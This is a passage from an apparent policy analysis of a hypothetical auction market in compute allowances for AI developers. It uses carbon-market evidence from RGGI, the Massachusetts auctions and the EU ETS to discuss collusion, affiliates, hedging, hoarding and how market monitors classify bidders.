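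### Ten bidders in Massachusetts

The carbon auctions that Massachusetts runs for its own power plants are the closest real case to a compute auction, though they still have about twice as many bidders as the invented market. The figures below come from Potomac Economics' *Market Monitor Report on the Electricity Generator Emissions Limits Program* (2025) and its reports of the same name for March 2026 and June 2026:

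| Auction | Vintage | Bidders | Allowances offered | Ratio of bids to supply | Price per metric ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2026 | 10 | 716,404 | 2.9 | $22.00 |
| December 2025 | 2027 | 7 | 347,008 | 2.7 | $13.08 |
| March 2026 | 2026 | 10 | 716,404 | 2.8 | $30.00 |
| March 2026 | 2027 | 11 | 347,008 | 3.1 | $18.04 |
| June 2026 | 2026 | 11 | 1,907,613 | 2.0 | $20.07 |
| June 2026 | 2027 | 10 | 347,008 | 3.3 | $18.53 |

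The price of 2026 allowances nearly doubled between September 2025 and March 2026, then fell by a third in three months. Potomac Economics attributes the rise to higher bids from most participants, who apparently came to expect the surplus of allowances to shrink sooner. It gives no reason for the fall, but the state offered 2.7 times as many 2026 allowances in June as in March, which probably contributed. A compute regulator could avoid some of this price movement by offering the same number of allowances at each auction.

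The 2027 allowances were always cheaper than the 2026 allowances because most companies wanted allowances they could use for 2026. The price difference was almost $12 in March but only $1.54 in June, when companies were also buying 2026 allowances for their expected 2027 emissions.

Bid prices varied widely in all three auctions. Potomac Economics attributes this to companies having little market information about what an allowance was worth and to some power plants earning very high margins at certain hours. Both reasons would apply to compute. A new market would have no past prices, and a developer close to releasing a valuable model might pay many times what its rivals would. A high bid is therefore weak evidence that a company is trying to corner the market. Bids also vary widely in larger markets, such as RGGI, where they ranged from $2.69 to $200 in June.

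Potomac Economics found no significant concerns about competition in any of the three auctions, and most allowances went to companies that would need them for 2026. The *Quarterly Market Report* on the same market found that companies had generally bought and sold in line with their expected needs. An auction with ten bidders can therefore work, but power plants' needs are much easier to estimate than AI developers', and Massachusetts has twice as many bidders to keep one another in check.

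### Collusion, affiliates and published bids

Suppose the five developers in the invented market each agree to bid for 10% fewer allowances than they need. Together they give up 100 allowances, F wins them, and the price falls from $3 million to $2 million. Each developer gains between $60 million (E) and $280 million (A). E could not have changed the price alone, but it has no reason to break the deal, because if it asked for its full 80 allowances, part of F's first bid would lose and the price would return to $3 million.

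Bidders can sometimes collude without meeting privately. Before an Austrian auction of mobile-phone spectrum, Telekom Austria announced that it would be satisfied with two of the 12 blocks if the other five bidders behaved similarly. Bidding stopped after a couple of rounds, and each company got two blocks. Burtraw and colleagues warn that companies in a carbon market could disguise a call for lower bids as concern for the environment. AI developers could disguise one as a public promise to slow down. A regulator would find it hard to ban such promises, since it may want slower development, but a high reserve price would make it less profitable to collude through them.

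A company can get around its purchase limit by bidding through affiliates. RGGI's market monitor defines affiliates broadly, to include subsidiaries of a parent company with a large interest in a compliance entity, and firms with substantial control over a plant's operation. California makes associated companies divide one purchase limit among themselves. Bidders there must also disclose any investigation of themselves or certain associated companies for breaking market rules in the past ten years, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Auction Information*.

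In the invented market, suppose C owns a large share of E. Under a 25 percent limit, the two can buy 500 allowances between them if the regulator treats them as separate firms, but only 250 if it treats them as affiliates, which is 30 fewer than they need. F might also be buying secretly for B. RGGI's advisers recommended requiring anyone acting for another party to disclose it, and their 2008 slides add that the regulator should keep this information private.

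The advisers would publish the price, the winners and the quantity each won, but keep individual bids and the names of losing bidders secret. Cramton would also publish the total demand at each price below the clearing price. In practice, Potomac Economics' reports on RGGI name the potential bidders, list the quantities won by unnamed bidders, and give the range and average of the bids. The California Air Resources Board, in its *February 2026 Joint Auction #46 Summary Results Report* (2026), describes its approach as a balance between transparency and protecting bidders' market positions.

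Hiding the names works for RGGI because its auctions have many winners, with 34 in March and 46 in June. With five developers, everyone would know that the bidder with 350 allowances was A and could guess at its plans. Even publishing total demand would help A, which could subtract its own bid to learn how much the others had asked for in total. But the Massachusetts auctions show that too little information also hurts bidders. A reasonable compromise is to publish the price and the number of allowances sold right away, and each winner's purchases only after a long delay.

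The regulator should have full access to bidders' data. Massachusetts requires bidders in its RGGI auctions to hand over any data the state considers necessary for monitoring, according to the Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Bid Selection*. For a compute auction, the data would have to include forecasts of each developer's training runs, because bids alone cannot show whether a developer needs the allowances it is buying.

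## Hedging, speculation and stockpiling told apart

Suppose developer B in the invented market needs 250 allowances this year and owns 310. The extra 60 are a stockpile whatever B's reason for holding them, but a regulator should worry about only some of those reasons. B may be keeping a safety margin in case its forecast is wrong. It may be hedging, which here means fixing the cost of allowances it will need in later years. It may be banking allowances because it expects the price to rise, or dealing, which means holding stock to sell to others. Or it may be hoarding allowances to push up the price or keep them from its rivals.

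| Motive | Effect on supply and price | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Ties up a small part of the supply until the deadline | The surplus is about as large as past forecasting errors and shrinks as the deadline approaches |
| Hedge | Raises today's price but reduces later demand | Signed contracts or a planned training run of about the same size |
| Banking for a price rise | Raises today's price and lowers later prices | The surplus bears no relation to the firm's own plans, and the firm sells once the price has risen |
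| Dealing | Little overall effect | Customer orders or futures sales match the stock |
| Hoarding | Cuts supply when others need it and raises the price | The firm refuses offers well above what the allowances are worth to it in use or later resale |

Safety margins add up, so ordinary caution could cause a shortage without any hoarding. Xpansiv's *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) Quarterly Market Report* (2026), written by a broker, assumes that power companies keep 5 percent more allowances than they need, a margin of 13 million over the current control period. If the five developers in the invented market did the same, they would want 50 extra allowances in a market with none to spare. They would probably want even more, because their needs are hard to forecast.

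Hedges can be much larger. *Cap and Trade with Imperfect Hedging* (Biais, Hombert and colleagues, 2026) found that companies in the EU market hold enough allowances and futures to cover two years of emissions on average. They have good reason to hedge, because at €50 a ton, allowances would cost the average company in the sample the equivalent of 40 percent of its pre-tax profit. Companies with less capital store fewer allowances, buy them later in the year and rely more on futures, which require less money up front. A rich developer and a startup with the same plans could therefore have very different balances in their registry accounts.

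Dealers are often on the other side of these futures. Suppose a bank buys an allowance for $3 million with money borrowed at 5 percent, and at the same time sells a futures contract to deliver it in a year. The bank needs $3.15 million to break even. Biais and colleagues found that EU futures cost about 0.8 percent a year more than this break-even price, which would give the bank a profit of about $25,000 whether the price of allowances rises or falls. Its account may hold hundreds of allowances, all of which it has already agreed to deliver to someone else.

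Together these holdings can use up most of a surplus. Xpansiv expected RGGI to end 2026 with 44 million banked allowances. Subtracting safety margins leaves 31 million, and firms with no obligation to surrender allowances may hold as many as 30 million. Some power companies were also keeping allowances to cover electricity they had sold for 2027. The supply left after such commitments is called the "float." *Measuring the 'float'* (Mazzacurati, 2025) takes the idea from the economists Quemin and Pahle. A small float makes it more likely that firms that must have allowances will pay whatever the remaining holders ask, which is known as a squeeze.

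Mazzacurati, who studies the EU market for ESMA, also explains why the float is hard to measure. A company may hedge and speculate under the same legal identifier, and a bank's subsidiary may trade both for clients and for itself. Futures are an imperfect guide to later needs because traders can replace an expiring contract with a later one. A regulator would have to judge each position separately, since one firm can have several motives at once.

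### Banking and the rate of interest

An allowance earns nothing while it sits in an account. A firm that pays $3 million for one and keeps it for a year gives up $150,000 in interest at 5 percent, so it will bank the allowance only if it expects a price of at least $3.15 million. If firms expect more than that, they buy now, which pushes up today's price. If they expect less, they sell. As long as firms are willing to bank some allowances, the two prices should settle at

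expected price next year = today's price × (1 + *r*)

where *r* is the interest rate plus any extra return that holders want for taking a risk.

Suppose the thousandth allowance in the invented market is worth $3 million this year but will be worth $5 million next year, because developers expect to have better uses for compute. Each additional allowance in a year is worth $10,000 less than the one before. Without banking, the price would rise by 67 percent, far more than the interest rate, so buyers bank allowances until they hold about 90. This year's price is then $3.90 million and next year's is $4.10 million, a rise of 5 percent.

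The same rule applies over longer periods. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009) describes a market in which firms start with a large stock of permits and gradually use it up before a stricter limit takes full effect. With interest at 10 percent, the competitive price starts at 0.449 and reaches its long-run level of 1 after eight periods.

News can move the price much faster. On 29 April 2026, RGGI announced that Virginia would rejoin on 1 July, six months earlier than most traders expected. Virginia's companies would need more allowances over the rest of the year than the state would add to the supply. By 4 May the price of December 2026 futures had reached $55.65, according to Xpansiv. The price fell to $37 after RGGI said on 8 May that it was monitoring the market. A compute regulator that announced a tighter cap should expect a similar rush to buy, and would have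 no reason to treat the early buyers as manipulators.

Traders can also expect the price to fall, because companies cannot use next year's allowances early. In July 2026, RGGI futures for December 2026 cost about $44, while those for December 2027 cost about $41. A company with a spare allowance could have sold it for delivery in 2026, arranged to buy a replacement a year later and kept the $3 difference. An expected price rise is therefore a poor explanation for holding a surplus at such a time. The company may be very cautious or hoping for a squeeze.

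### Do speculators help?

Speculators buy or sell to profit from a change in price. In the banking example, whether a fund or developers bank the 90 allowances, developers give up computing worth about $310 million this year and gain computing worth about $410 million next year. A fund that moves allowances from a year of plenty to a year of shortage is useful even if it does so only for profit.

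Financial firms also give companies someone to trade with. A developer that needs 30 allowances in July may find no other developer with any to spare until December. *On the role of financial investors in carbon markets* (Mansanet-Bataller and Pardo, 2023) examined weekly reports of positions in EU futures and concluded that financial firms mostly sell futures and buy allowances to deliver, as the bank in the earlier example did. Only a small part of their positions would gain from a higher price. AFME's *Limiting the role of financial firms in the EU ETS* argues that restricting these firms would make trading more expensive for companies, though AFME represents financial firms and has an interest in that conclusion.

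The opposing case starts with the fact that the supply of allowances is capped. When speculators bid up the price of wheat, farmers can plant more, but a higher allowance price does not create more allowances unless the regulator has a reserve to sell. The supply also depends on politics, so traders may be guessing what a government will do instead of studying what companies need. Quemin and Pahle (2023), in *Financials threaten to undermine the functioning of emissions markets*, accept that financial firms perform necessary functions but argue that too much speculation could stop the market from working properly. They also find that regulators lack good tools for telling when speculation has become excessive.

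Speculators can exploit a rule meant to stabilize the market. The EU's Market Stability Reserve cuts the number of allowances at auction when too many are in circulation. In *Impact of financial actors on the European carbon market*, a report for a Polish power company, Roques, Duquesne and Bourcier (2022) point out that a large number may reflect speculators' holdings instead of weak demand. If funds buy allowances and keep them, those allowances can count as a surplus and trigger a cut in supply, which raises the value of the funds' holdings. Roques and colleagues recommend a rule based on price instead. A compute regulator that cut its cap whenever firms had many unused allowances would create the same problem.

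Whether speculators have distorted carbon prices is disputed, but the argument in their favor depends on competition among them. If a dozen funds own allowances, a developer can refuse a bad offer and try another fund. If there is only one fund and five developers, the fund may be the only seller, and its profit could come from the developers' lack of alternatives rather than from predicting a shortage well.

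### Hoarding to raise the allowance price

Hahn (1981) worked out how a firm could profit by manipulating the allowance market itself. This work was a thesis chapter that became a journal article in 1984. In the model, one large firm knows that its trades affect the price, while many small firms take the price as given. The regulator gives out allowances for free, and firms must use them in the same period.

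Suppose that developer A has cancelled a project and has 100 spare allowances that are worthless to it. The other developers would pay $3 million each for all 100, and the price would be $50,000 higher for every allowance A held back. Selling them all brings in $300 million. Selling only 80 raises the price to $4 million and brings in $320 million, so A earns $20 million more by leaving 20 unused. Withholding pays when

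allowances still sold × rise in price > allowances withheld × original price

A gains $1 million on each of the 80 allowances it sells and gives up $3 million on each of the 20 it holds back, so it comes out $20 million ahead. If A had only 10 of the 100 spare allowances and other firms sold the rest, holding back 5 would raise the price to $3.25 million, but A's income would fall from $30 million to about $16 million.

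If such a firm has any use for its spare allowances, Hahn's model predicts that it will use more itself, even for work worth less than the market price. In a compute market, it could run low-value experiments with allowances that a rival would have paid much more for, leaving no stockpile for the regulator to find.

In Hahn's model, a firm's incentive to move the price depends on how much it buys or sells, not on its size. A large developer that receives exactly as many allowances as it wants to use has no reason to move the price. One that must buy gains from a *lower* price, so it buys too little, as A did when it reduced its bid in the auction example. The theory therefore applies most directly to a fund, which can profit only by selling, and to a developer with far more free allowances than it needs.

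Banking gives a large seller more time to exploit its position. In the research that Montero reviews, such a seller keeps too much of its stock at first, so the price starts above the competitive level. The price rises at less than the rate of interest once the small firms have used up their stocks. A large buyer has less power because other firms expect the price to recover and refuse to sell cheaply. In Montero's example, a buyer that starts with no stock lowers the initial price only from 0.449 to 0.429.

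Buyers usually want low prices, but *Market Power in Emission Permit Markets* (Hintermann, 2013) shows that a power company may gain from expensive allowances if they also make electricity more expensive. Suppose a company emits 50 tons to generate 100 megawatt-hours, and each extra euro on the allowance price adds €0.70 to the price of a megawatt-hour. When the allowance price rises by one euro, the company pays €50 more for allowances but earns €70 more from its customers. An AI developer with unusually efficient models could benefit in the same way if its rivals passed on their higher costs.

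### Hoarding to hold back rivals

A firm may also accept a loss on allowances to gain in its product market. *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights* (Misiolek and Elder, 1989) models a large firm that competes with small firms for both customers and allowances. Each allowance it keeps from them raises their costs and reduces what they can produce. The large firm can then sell more, charge more, or both. It therefore wants more allowances than it would in Hahn's model, and may buy more than it can use.

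*The Effect of Market Power in Emission Permit Markets* (Godby, 1997) gives an example of a small firm that can make one unit of a product for $15 and sell it for $125. Without a permit, the firm would have to spend $200 on pollution controls, so it would shut down. The permit is worth $110 to the firm, and a large competitor can force the firm out of the market by paying more than that for the permit.

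The strategy works only if the large firm can move the allowance price and its rivals have no cheap way to do without allowances. Much of the competing production must also take place where the cap applies, because rivals elsewhere would be unaffected. The firm's extra profit from customers must exceed its loss on the allowances. Godby compares the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. Hoarding can be easier because the gain may come at once rather than after years of losses.

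In Godby's laboratory experiments, dominant firms repeatedly used permits to exclude their rivals, and trading sometimes made the market less efficient. Montero doubts that the effect would be easy to find in real trading data. In one numerical example, a firm with power in both the permit and product markets trades exactly as many permits as a competitive firm would, although prices in both markets are higher. A regulator that looked only at trades would miss the problem, because the extra permits the firm keeps to harm its rivals are offset by those it frees up by restricting its own production.

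AI developers meet several of the conditions better than power companies do. A power company that denies allowances to one competitor still faces many others selling identical electricity. AI has fewer leading developers, and one of them could lose customers and staff if it were delayed by a few months. A large training run may also be impossible to do in part, so the last 20 allowances can matter more to a developer than the first 20.

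The strategy could still be expensive. Suppose A needs 350 allowances but buys 400 at auction, leaving the other developers with 600 instead of 650. If each missing allowance raises the price by $10,000, the price goes from $3 million to $3.5 million. A pays $175 million for the 50 allowances it will never use and another $175 million because the other 350 now cost more. To make a profit, it must gain more than $350 million from its rivals' difficulties. If it had received its first 350 allowances for free, it would only have to gain more than $175 million.

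A would also bear the whole cost but share the benefit, because if C has to abandon a model, some of its customers will go to B, D and E, or to foreign developers outside the cap. The strategy therefore makes most sense for a developer that expects to win most of those customers, and much less sense if developers abroad sell close substitutes.

This kind of hoarding is harder to detect than the kind in Hahn's model because the firm can profit without selling any allowances, so a market monitor that looked for suspicious resales would find none.

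### Four test cases

**A developer buys allowances early for a training run it plans to start in 18 months.** C needs 200 allowances this year but owns 320, and says the other 120 are for that run. This looks like a hedge, and a shorter one than is usual for EU companies. Orders for chips and power would support C's account if they match the size of the run. The regulator would class the 120 as a stockpile if it counted only one year's need, but not if it counted two.

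Even if C's plans are real, its purchase may still be meant to hurt its rivals in the meantime. A regulator could test this by seeing how C responds to a loan offer in which another developer uses the 120 allowances now, returns 120 before the run starts and pays a fee. If an exchange guarantees the return, a firm that only wants a hedge should be willing to accept, while a firm that wants to keep the allowances from its rivals would refuse.

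**A cloud provider buys for its customers.** The provider owns 200 allowances and needs 180 of them for computing that customers have already contracted to buy. This is dealing, and the other 20 are working stock. The case is harder to judge if the provider also develops its own AI models, as several large ones do. It could refuse to supply a rival developer and claim that it was holding the 20 for other customers. Keeping customers' allowances in a separate account from its own would make that claim checkable.

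**A fund sells into a shortage.** F buys 50 allowances at $3 million each and sells them all a year later at $4.5 million each, after a new product has raised demand. It makes $75 million, but its sales also keep the price from rising further, so this is useful banking. If F had instead bought and sold within a single year in which developers needed every allowance, it would have created the shortage it profited from. If F sells 30 at a very high price and keeps the other 20 past the deadline, it is behaving like the large seller in Hahn's model.

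**A leading developer lets allowances expire.** If the rules do not permit banking and A lets 50 allowances lapse when the price is $3 million each, it forgoes $150 million. Hedging, banking and dealing cannot explain this, since each pays off only if somebody eventually uses the allowances. The remaining explanations are a safety margin, a mistake or hoarding.

Something similar happened in the first phase of the EU market, when companies could not carry allowances into 2008. Hintermann found that ten large power companies let 33.5 million allowances expire, 19.7 million of them held by Germany's RWE. To test whether the surpluses were safety margins, Hintermann compared their size in April 2007 with the likely error in the companies' forecasts. Beyond what it needed for the rest of the year, RWE held a surplus of about 10 percent of its 2007 emissions. A simple forecast of its fossil-fuel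 output, based on public data, was off by only 2.1 percent on average.

Hintermann considers the surplus too large to be a sensible precaution but says the evidence does not prove manipulation. The 33.5 million allowances equalled less than 2 percent of the ten companies' emissions over the three years, and the price had fallen almost to zero by the end, so the companies gave up little by letting them expire. A surplus of 10 percent would be even weaker evidence against an AI developer, whose needs are much harder to predict. The price on the last day matters more than the size of the surplus, because few developers would waste $150 million through caution alone.

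If allowances never expired, A could keep the 50 indefinitely and describe them as a hedge for some future model. An expiry date would force A to use them, sell them or take an obvious loss, but it would also prevent C from saving allowances for its run in 18 months.

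## Sorting bidders by what they hold and what they need

A market monitor can rarely tell why a firm is keeping allowances, but it knows how many the firm holds and can estimate how many it will owe. Potomac Economics compares these two numbers to sort all participants in the RGGI market into three classes.

A firm that owes no allowances is an investor without compliance obligations. This group includes funds and most banks, whatever their reasons for buying. A firm that does owe allowances is a compliance-oriented entity if it appears to buy and hold them mainly to meet its obligations. It is an investor with compliance obligations if it holds so many more than it will probably owe that it seems to be buying for resale or some other gain as well.

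The monitor also reports totals for two overlapping groups. Compliance entities are all firms with obligations, and investors are all firms that appear to buy for gain. A power company with a very large surplus belongs to both groups, so the two groups' shares of an auction can add up to more than 100 percent.

To decide whether a power company's surplus makes it an investor, Potomac Economics starts with a forecast of the company's share of all obligations through the end of the control period. It also considers the total number of allowances in circulation, because somebody has to hold the market's surplus. One natural way to combine these figures is to expect a company with 10 percent of the obligations to hold about 10 percent of the allowances. Its expected holding would have been 11.3 million allowances in June 2024 and 17.5 million at the end of 2025, so a holding of 17 million would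 have looked about 50 percent too large in June 2024 but ordinary at the end of 2025.

The last test is where the company sends its allowances. Large transfers to unaffiliated firms suggest that it is a dealer, while transfers to a sister company that runs a power plant do not. Potomac Economics does not publish a formula for combining the tests, or say how large a surplus must be before it classifies a company as an investor.

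A company can change class when it trades or when new information arrives, and the monitor then revises its earlier figures. A company's class does not imply wrongdoing. Potomac Economics checks for hoarding separately, by adding each firm's futures and options to its allowances and comparing the total with demand. It found no evidence of anticompetitive conduct in the first quarter of 2026.

### The classes in RGGI's auctions

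RGGI's 72nd auction, in June 2026, attracted 31 compliance-oriented entities and 24 investors. The compliance-oriented entities bought 51 percent of the allowances, down from 57 percent in March. All compliance entities, including investors with obligations, bought 58 percent, below the average of 71 percent over the first 72 auctions. Investors with obligations therefore bought 7 percent, and firms with no obligations bought the other 42 percent.

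That was not unusual for the past year or so. Caiazza's *The RGGI Dilemma* reports that firms with no obligations bought between 35 and 47 percent of the allowances at each of six auctions. Caiazza is a longstanding critic of RGGI, but the figures come from the monitor's reports.

Investors also seem to have bid higher prices in June. Potomac Economics reports that compliance-oriented entities made 58 percent of the bids by quantity. Since bidders asked for 2.4 times the supply, these entities won roughly 37 percent of what they bid for, while investors won about 49 percent. Investors could have bid more because they expected prices to rise, or because customers had already ordered allowances from them for later delivery.

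After the auction, compliance-oriented entities held 65 percent of all allowances in circulation, and Potomac Economics believed that firms were holding 78 percent for compliance. The second figure is higher because it also includes some allowances held by investors with compliance obligations.

Both shares can change substantially within two years. Compliance-oriented entities held only 37 percent in June 2024, according to Potomac Economics' *Secondary Market Report* for that quarter, and 62 percent by the end of September 2025, according to the 2025 report.

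| End of | Allowances in circulation | Held by compliance-oriented entities | Believed held for compliance | Remainder, held for investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 113 million | 37% | 44% | 63 million |
| September 2025 | 160 million | 62% | 64% | 58 million |
| December 2025 | 175 million | 71% | 74% | 46 million |
| March 2026 | 160 million | 67% | 80% | 33 million |
| June 2026 | 178 million | About 65% | 79% | 37 million |

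The shares were probably low in June 2024 because power companies had surrendered allowances in March to settle what they owed for the previous control period. They then built up their holdings again. Investors' holdings changed little, from about 63 million allowances in June 2024 to 58 million in September 2025. A regulator that looked only at percentages could mistake the period after a surrender deadline for a rise in speculation.

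The change between December 2025 and March 2026 is harder to explain, because the share held by compliance-oriented entities fell while the share believed held for compliance rose. Potomac Economics may have moved a large power company from the compliance-oriented class to the investors with obligations. The company's allowances would then no longer count toward the first share, but those it needed for compliance would still count toward the second. The published totals don't show whether this happened.

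Allowances "held for compliance" also include more than companies already owe. RGGI, Inc.'s *Market Activity Statement* (2026), issued on 8 May, put the surplus over current obligations at around 60 million allowances. About 160 million were in circulation, so companies needed roughly 100 million to cover emissions up to that point. That is 27 million fewer than the monitor believed they were holding for compliance at the end of March. Some of those 27 million were for the rest of 2026 and some for later years. Xpansiv's *RGGI Market Update* (2026) describes power companies with allowances for 2027 as unlikely to sell them now.

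The monitor's latest report came out on 10 November 2026. According to *RGGI Is Running Out of Gas* (Caiazza, 2026), it combines the usual account of trading with an estimate of the surplus up to the 1 March 2027 deadline. Outsiders can therefore check the forecast for the whole market, but they cannot check how the monitor classifies a particular company, because it shows companies' shares of demand without their names.

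### The invented market

Suppose the invented market has 1,100 allowances in circulation, 1,000 for this year and 100 banked from earlier. The fourth column below shows each firm's allowances, capped at its need. The last column compares the firm's holdings with what it would hold if the firms divided the 1,100 in proportion to need.

| Firm | Holds | Needs | Covered by need | Surplus or shortfall | Proportional share | Holdings as a percentage of that share |
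|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 350 | 350 | +150 | 385 | 130% |
| B | 190 | 250 | 190 | −60 | 275 | 69% |
| C | 150 | 200 | 150 | −50 | 220 | 68% |
| D | 160 | 120 | 120 | +40 | 132 | 121% |
| E | 30 | 80 | 30 | −50 | 88 | 34% |
| F | 70 | 0 | 0 | +70 | 0 | – |
| Total | 1,100 | 1,000 | 840 | +100 | 1,100 | |

Bidders need 840 of the allowances they hold, or 76 percent of the total. Bidder A stands out, holding 143 percent of its need and 130 percent of its proportional share. D also holds more than it needs, while B, C and E are short by a combined 160 allowances.

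F is an investor because it has no obligation. The class of A and D depends on the margin, and the regulator's published figures would change with it:

| Margin above proportional share | Developers classed as investors | Held by compliance-oriented entities | Believed held for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A and D | 34% | 76% |
| 25% | A | 48% | 80% |
| 35% | None | 94% | 94% |

With the 35 percent margin, the regulator would report that firms held 94 percent of allowances for compliance, although A and D had 190 more than they needed. This is because the monitor's method counts every allowance belonging to a compliance-oriented entity as held for compliance. A compute regulator should also publish the simpler figure, 76 percent, since it does not depend on how each entity is classified.

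Now suppose A announces a training run that raises its need to 500. Its holdings now equal its need and are only 5 percent above its new proportional share of 478, so A becomes a compliance-oriented entity at any of the three margins. Need now covers 990 allowances, or 90 percent of the total.

D's position looks worse, though D has done nothing. Total need has risen to 1,150 and D's share of it has fallen, so its 160 allowances are now 139 percent of its proportional share instead of 121 percent. D would be classed as an investor even at the 35 percent margin.

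Something similar may have happened in RGGI this spring. In March, Potomac Economics based its classes on obligations in the states then taking part. By June, after Virginia had announced its return, the forecast included Virginia's power plants. A company with no plants there would have had a smaller share of total obligations, so the same number of allowances would have looked larger relative to that share.

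A's announcement also doesn't help B, C and E, which still need 160 more allowances, because it makes A's 150 no easier to obtain. If A cancels the run in the autumn, it will have kept those allowances from its rivals for months while appearing to comply. An announcement alone should therefore not determine A's class, especially if A can withdraw it without penalty.

### Finding affiliates

A firm's class can also change when the regulator learns who owns it. Suppose F turns out to be a subsidiary of E. Considered separately, E has 30 of the 80 allowances it needs, and F has 70 and looks like a pure investor. Together they have 100 allowances and need 80, and F becomes part of a compliance entity.

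Potomac Economics counts parents, subsidiaries and sister companies as affiliates, along with any firm that runs a power plant or is responsible for buying the plant's allowances, even if the firm does not own the plant. It works from the information available and revises past transfer figures when it discovers a new connection.

The auction rules define such ties separately, because bidders with ties must share one purchase limit. Under RGGI, Inc.'s *Auction Notice for CO2 Allowance Auction 73* (2026), two bidders have a corporate association if one of them

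- holds more than 20 percent of any class of the other's listed shares, or the right to buy that many;
- holds or can appoint more than 20 percent of its directors;
- has more than 20 percent of its votes; or
- controls it in some other way, such as through a partnership agreement.

Two bidders controlled by the same third party have an indirect association. Both must report it, and the auction software rejects bids that exceed their shared limit.

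Firms can also have a bidding association without common ownership. Two firms have one if one agrees to help finance the other, if they bid as partners or share confidential information, or if they have any understanding about the allowances on sale, even an unwritten one. If a company authorizes another to bid for 1 million allowances on its behalf, its own limit falls by 1 million. RGGI, Inc. may disqualify a bidder that hides an association of either kind.

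A compute regulator would need both sets of rules because large cloud companies own parts of some AI developers and also supply them with chips. A cloud company with a 15 percent stake would fall below RGGI's threshold for shares, but an agreement to finance the developer's allowances would still create a bidding association. If the cloud company bought the allowances itself, it would also meet the monitor's definition of an affiliate.

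The regulator should not automatically combine the accounts of firms linked by ownership. Suppose a cloud provider with 100 spare allowances owns a quarter of a developer that is 100 short. Their combined accounts would show no shortage, but the provider may prefer to keep its allowances for its own models, which would leave the developer short. The regulator could combine the accounts when it enforces a purchase limit and examine them separately when it looks for shortages.

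### How US and EU regulators label traders

Futures regulators sort firms by their business rather than by their surplus. In the United States, any trader with at least 25 open contracts in RGGI futures must report its position to the CFTC every day. The CFTC publishes weekly totals for four main categories: producers and merchants, swap dealers, money managers, and others.

Producers and merchants use futures to manage risks from their own business in allowances. Potomac Economics considers this category the closest match to its compliance entities, but it may also include companies that help power plants comply without running any themselves. An investor without obligations would usually be classified as a swap dealer, a money manager or "other." At the end of March 2026, producers and merchants held 42 percent of the contracts to buy 2026 allowances on the main exchange.

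In the EU, ESMA's weekly reports group positions into five categories of holder: banks and investment firms, investment funds, other financial institutions, commercial companies, and operators that must surrender allowances. Within each category, the reports separate positions that reduce a commercial risk from the rest. If a power company held 100 contracts to cover its emissions and another 40 to bet on the price, the two would appear separately in the report.

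This table shows where each system would probably put the same firms:

| Firm | RGGI's monitor | CFTC | ESMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power company that buys what it needs | Compliance-oriented entity | Producer or merchant | Operator, reducing risk |
| Power company with a large surplus for resale | Investor with obligations | Producer or merchant | Operator, partly "other" positions |
| Company that buys allowances for other firms' plants | Affiliate of a compliance entity | Producer or merchant | Commercial company |
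| Bank that sells futures to power companies | Investor without obligations | Swap dealer | Bank or investment firm |
| Carbon fund | Investor without obligations | Money manager | Investment fund |

The CFTC's categories would not separate developer A from developer B, because both would be producers or merchants. ESMA's division of positions comes closest to separating hedging from speculation within one company, but it relies on the trader's own account of its purpose. RGGI's monitor does not have to rely on such an account because it can compare a company's allowances with an independent forecast, though its public classes do not split up a single company's futures.

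Outsiders would learn almost nothing about a compute market from public reports of this kind. The CFTC publishes a weekly report for a product only when more than 20 firms have reportable positions, and gives the number of traders in a category only if there are at least four. The invented market has only six firms. A compute regulator could still collect every position in confidence, ask developers to label their hedges, and check the labels against the developers' plans.

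### Errors in the classification

RGGI's monitor infers why a bidder holds allowances from how many it holds, but a bidder keeping a safety margin can hold as many as one that is hoarding. The classification can also depend on the margin chosen. RWE, the German power company whose 10 percent surplus Hintermann examined, would have been classified as an investor under a 5 percent margin and as a compliance-oriented entity under a 25 percent margin.

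A percentage margin also gives the largest firms the most room to hide a surplus. With a margin of 25 percent above its proportional share, A could hold 481 allowances without being classed as an investor. Even if F sold everything it had, the other developers would then have only 619 allowances, and they need 650. With the same margin, E could hold 110, only 30 more than it needs. A compute regulator could limit the problem by adding a fixed maximum, so that a developer with more than, say, 50 surplus allowances would no longer count as compliance-oriented.

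The transfer test has a different weakness. It counts frequent sales to other firms as evidence that a company belongs in the investor class, so a developer that regularly sells its spare allowances to firms in need looks more suspicious than one that refuses to sell.

Forecasts can also cause errors. If the regulator expected A to need 420 allowances instead of 350, A's proportional share would rise from 385 to 432. Its 500 allowances would be only 16 percent above that share, so with a margin of 20 percent, A would count as compliance-oriented. A 20 percent overestimate is plausible for a developer whose compute use may triple in a year.

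Forecasts can be far off even for power plants. When Caiazza improved a method for estimating Virginia's emissions, the projection for the whole region rose by 10 million tons a year. Companies in the other ten states had emitted about 86 million tons in 2025, so revising one state's estimate added the equivalent of more than a tenth of that total.

The forecast also stops at the end of the control period, on 31 December 2026. A power company that has already sold electricity for 2027 and bought allowances to match may look like an investor in autumn 2026 and a hedger in January 2027. A compute regulator could avoid this sudden change by always forecasting at least 18 months ahead, though a longer forecast would be less accurate.

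Finally, a firm may have already sold the allowances in its account for later delivery. Suppose F has sold futures to B for 60 of its 70 allowances. B will receive them in December, in time for the deadline, so need covers 900 of the 1,100 allowances instead of 840. F looks like a large investor but has only 10 left to sell. The monitor's hoarding check includes futures for this reason, and in a market this small the classes should include them too.

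### Bids, sales and dated plans

A regulator could learn more from how a developer behaves when allowances are scarce. Suppose B offers $6 million each for A's spare allowances. If A sells, it may make a large profit, but the allowances reach a firm that needs them. If A refuses and has no run planned, caution becomes a less convincing explanation for holding them. Such refusals are the most direct evidence of motive, but B may already have delayed a model by the time they form a pattern.

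Bids are available earlier but are harder to interpret. If A bid $4 million for an allowance and paid $3 million, its bid suggests that the allowance was worth about $4 million to it, so A would need a good reason to refuse $6 million from B. But a large bidder can profit by bidding less than an allowance is worth to it, so a refusal at $4.5 million would prove little. The regulator would also have to account for any change in A's plans after the auction.

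Dated plans for training runs would improve the forecast most. Before each auction, a developer would tell the regulator in confidence when its next large run would start, which chips it would use and how many allowances it would need. The regulator would count those allowances toward the developer's need until the start date. If A planned to start on 1 September and the job logs showed no run by October, the regulator would return A's forecast to 350 and require A to explain the other 150 allowances.

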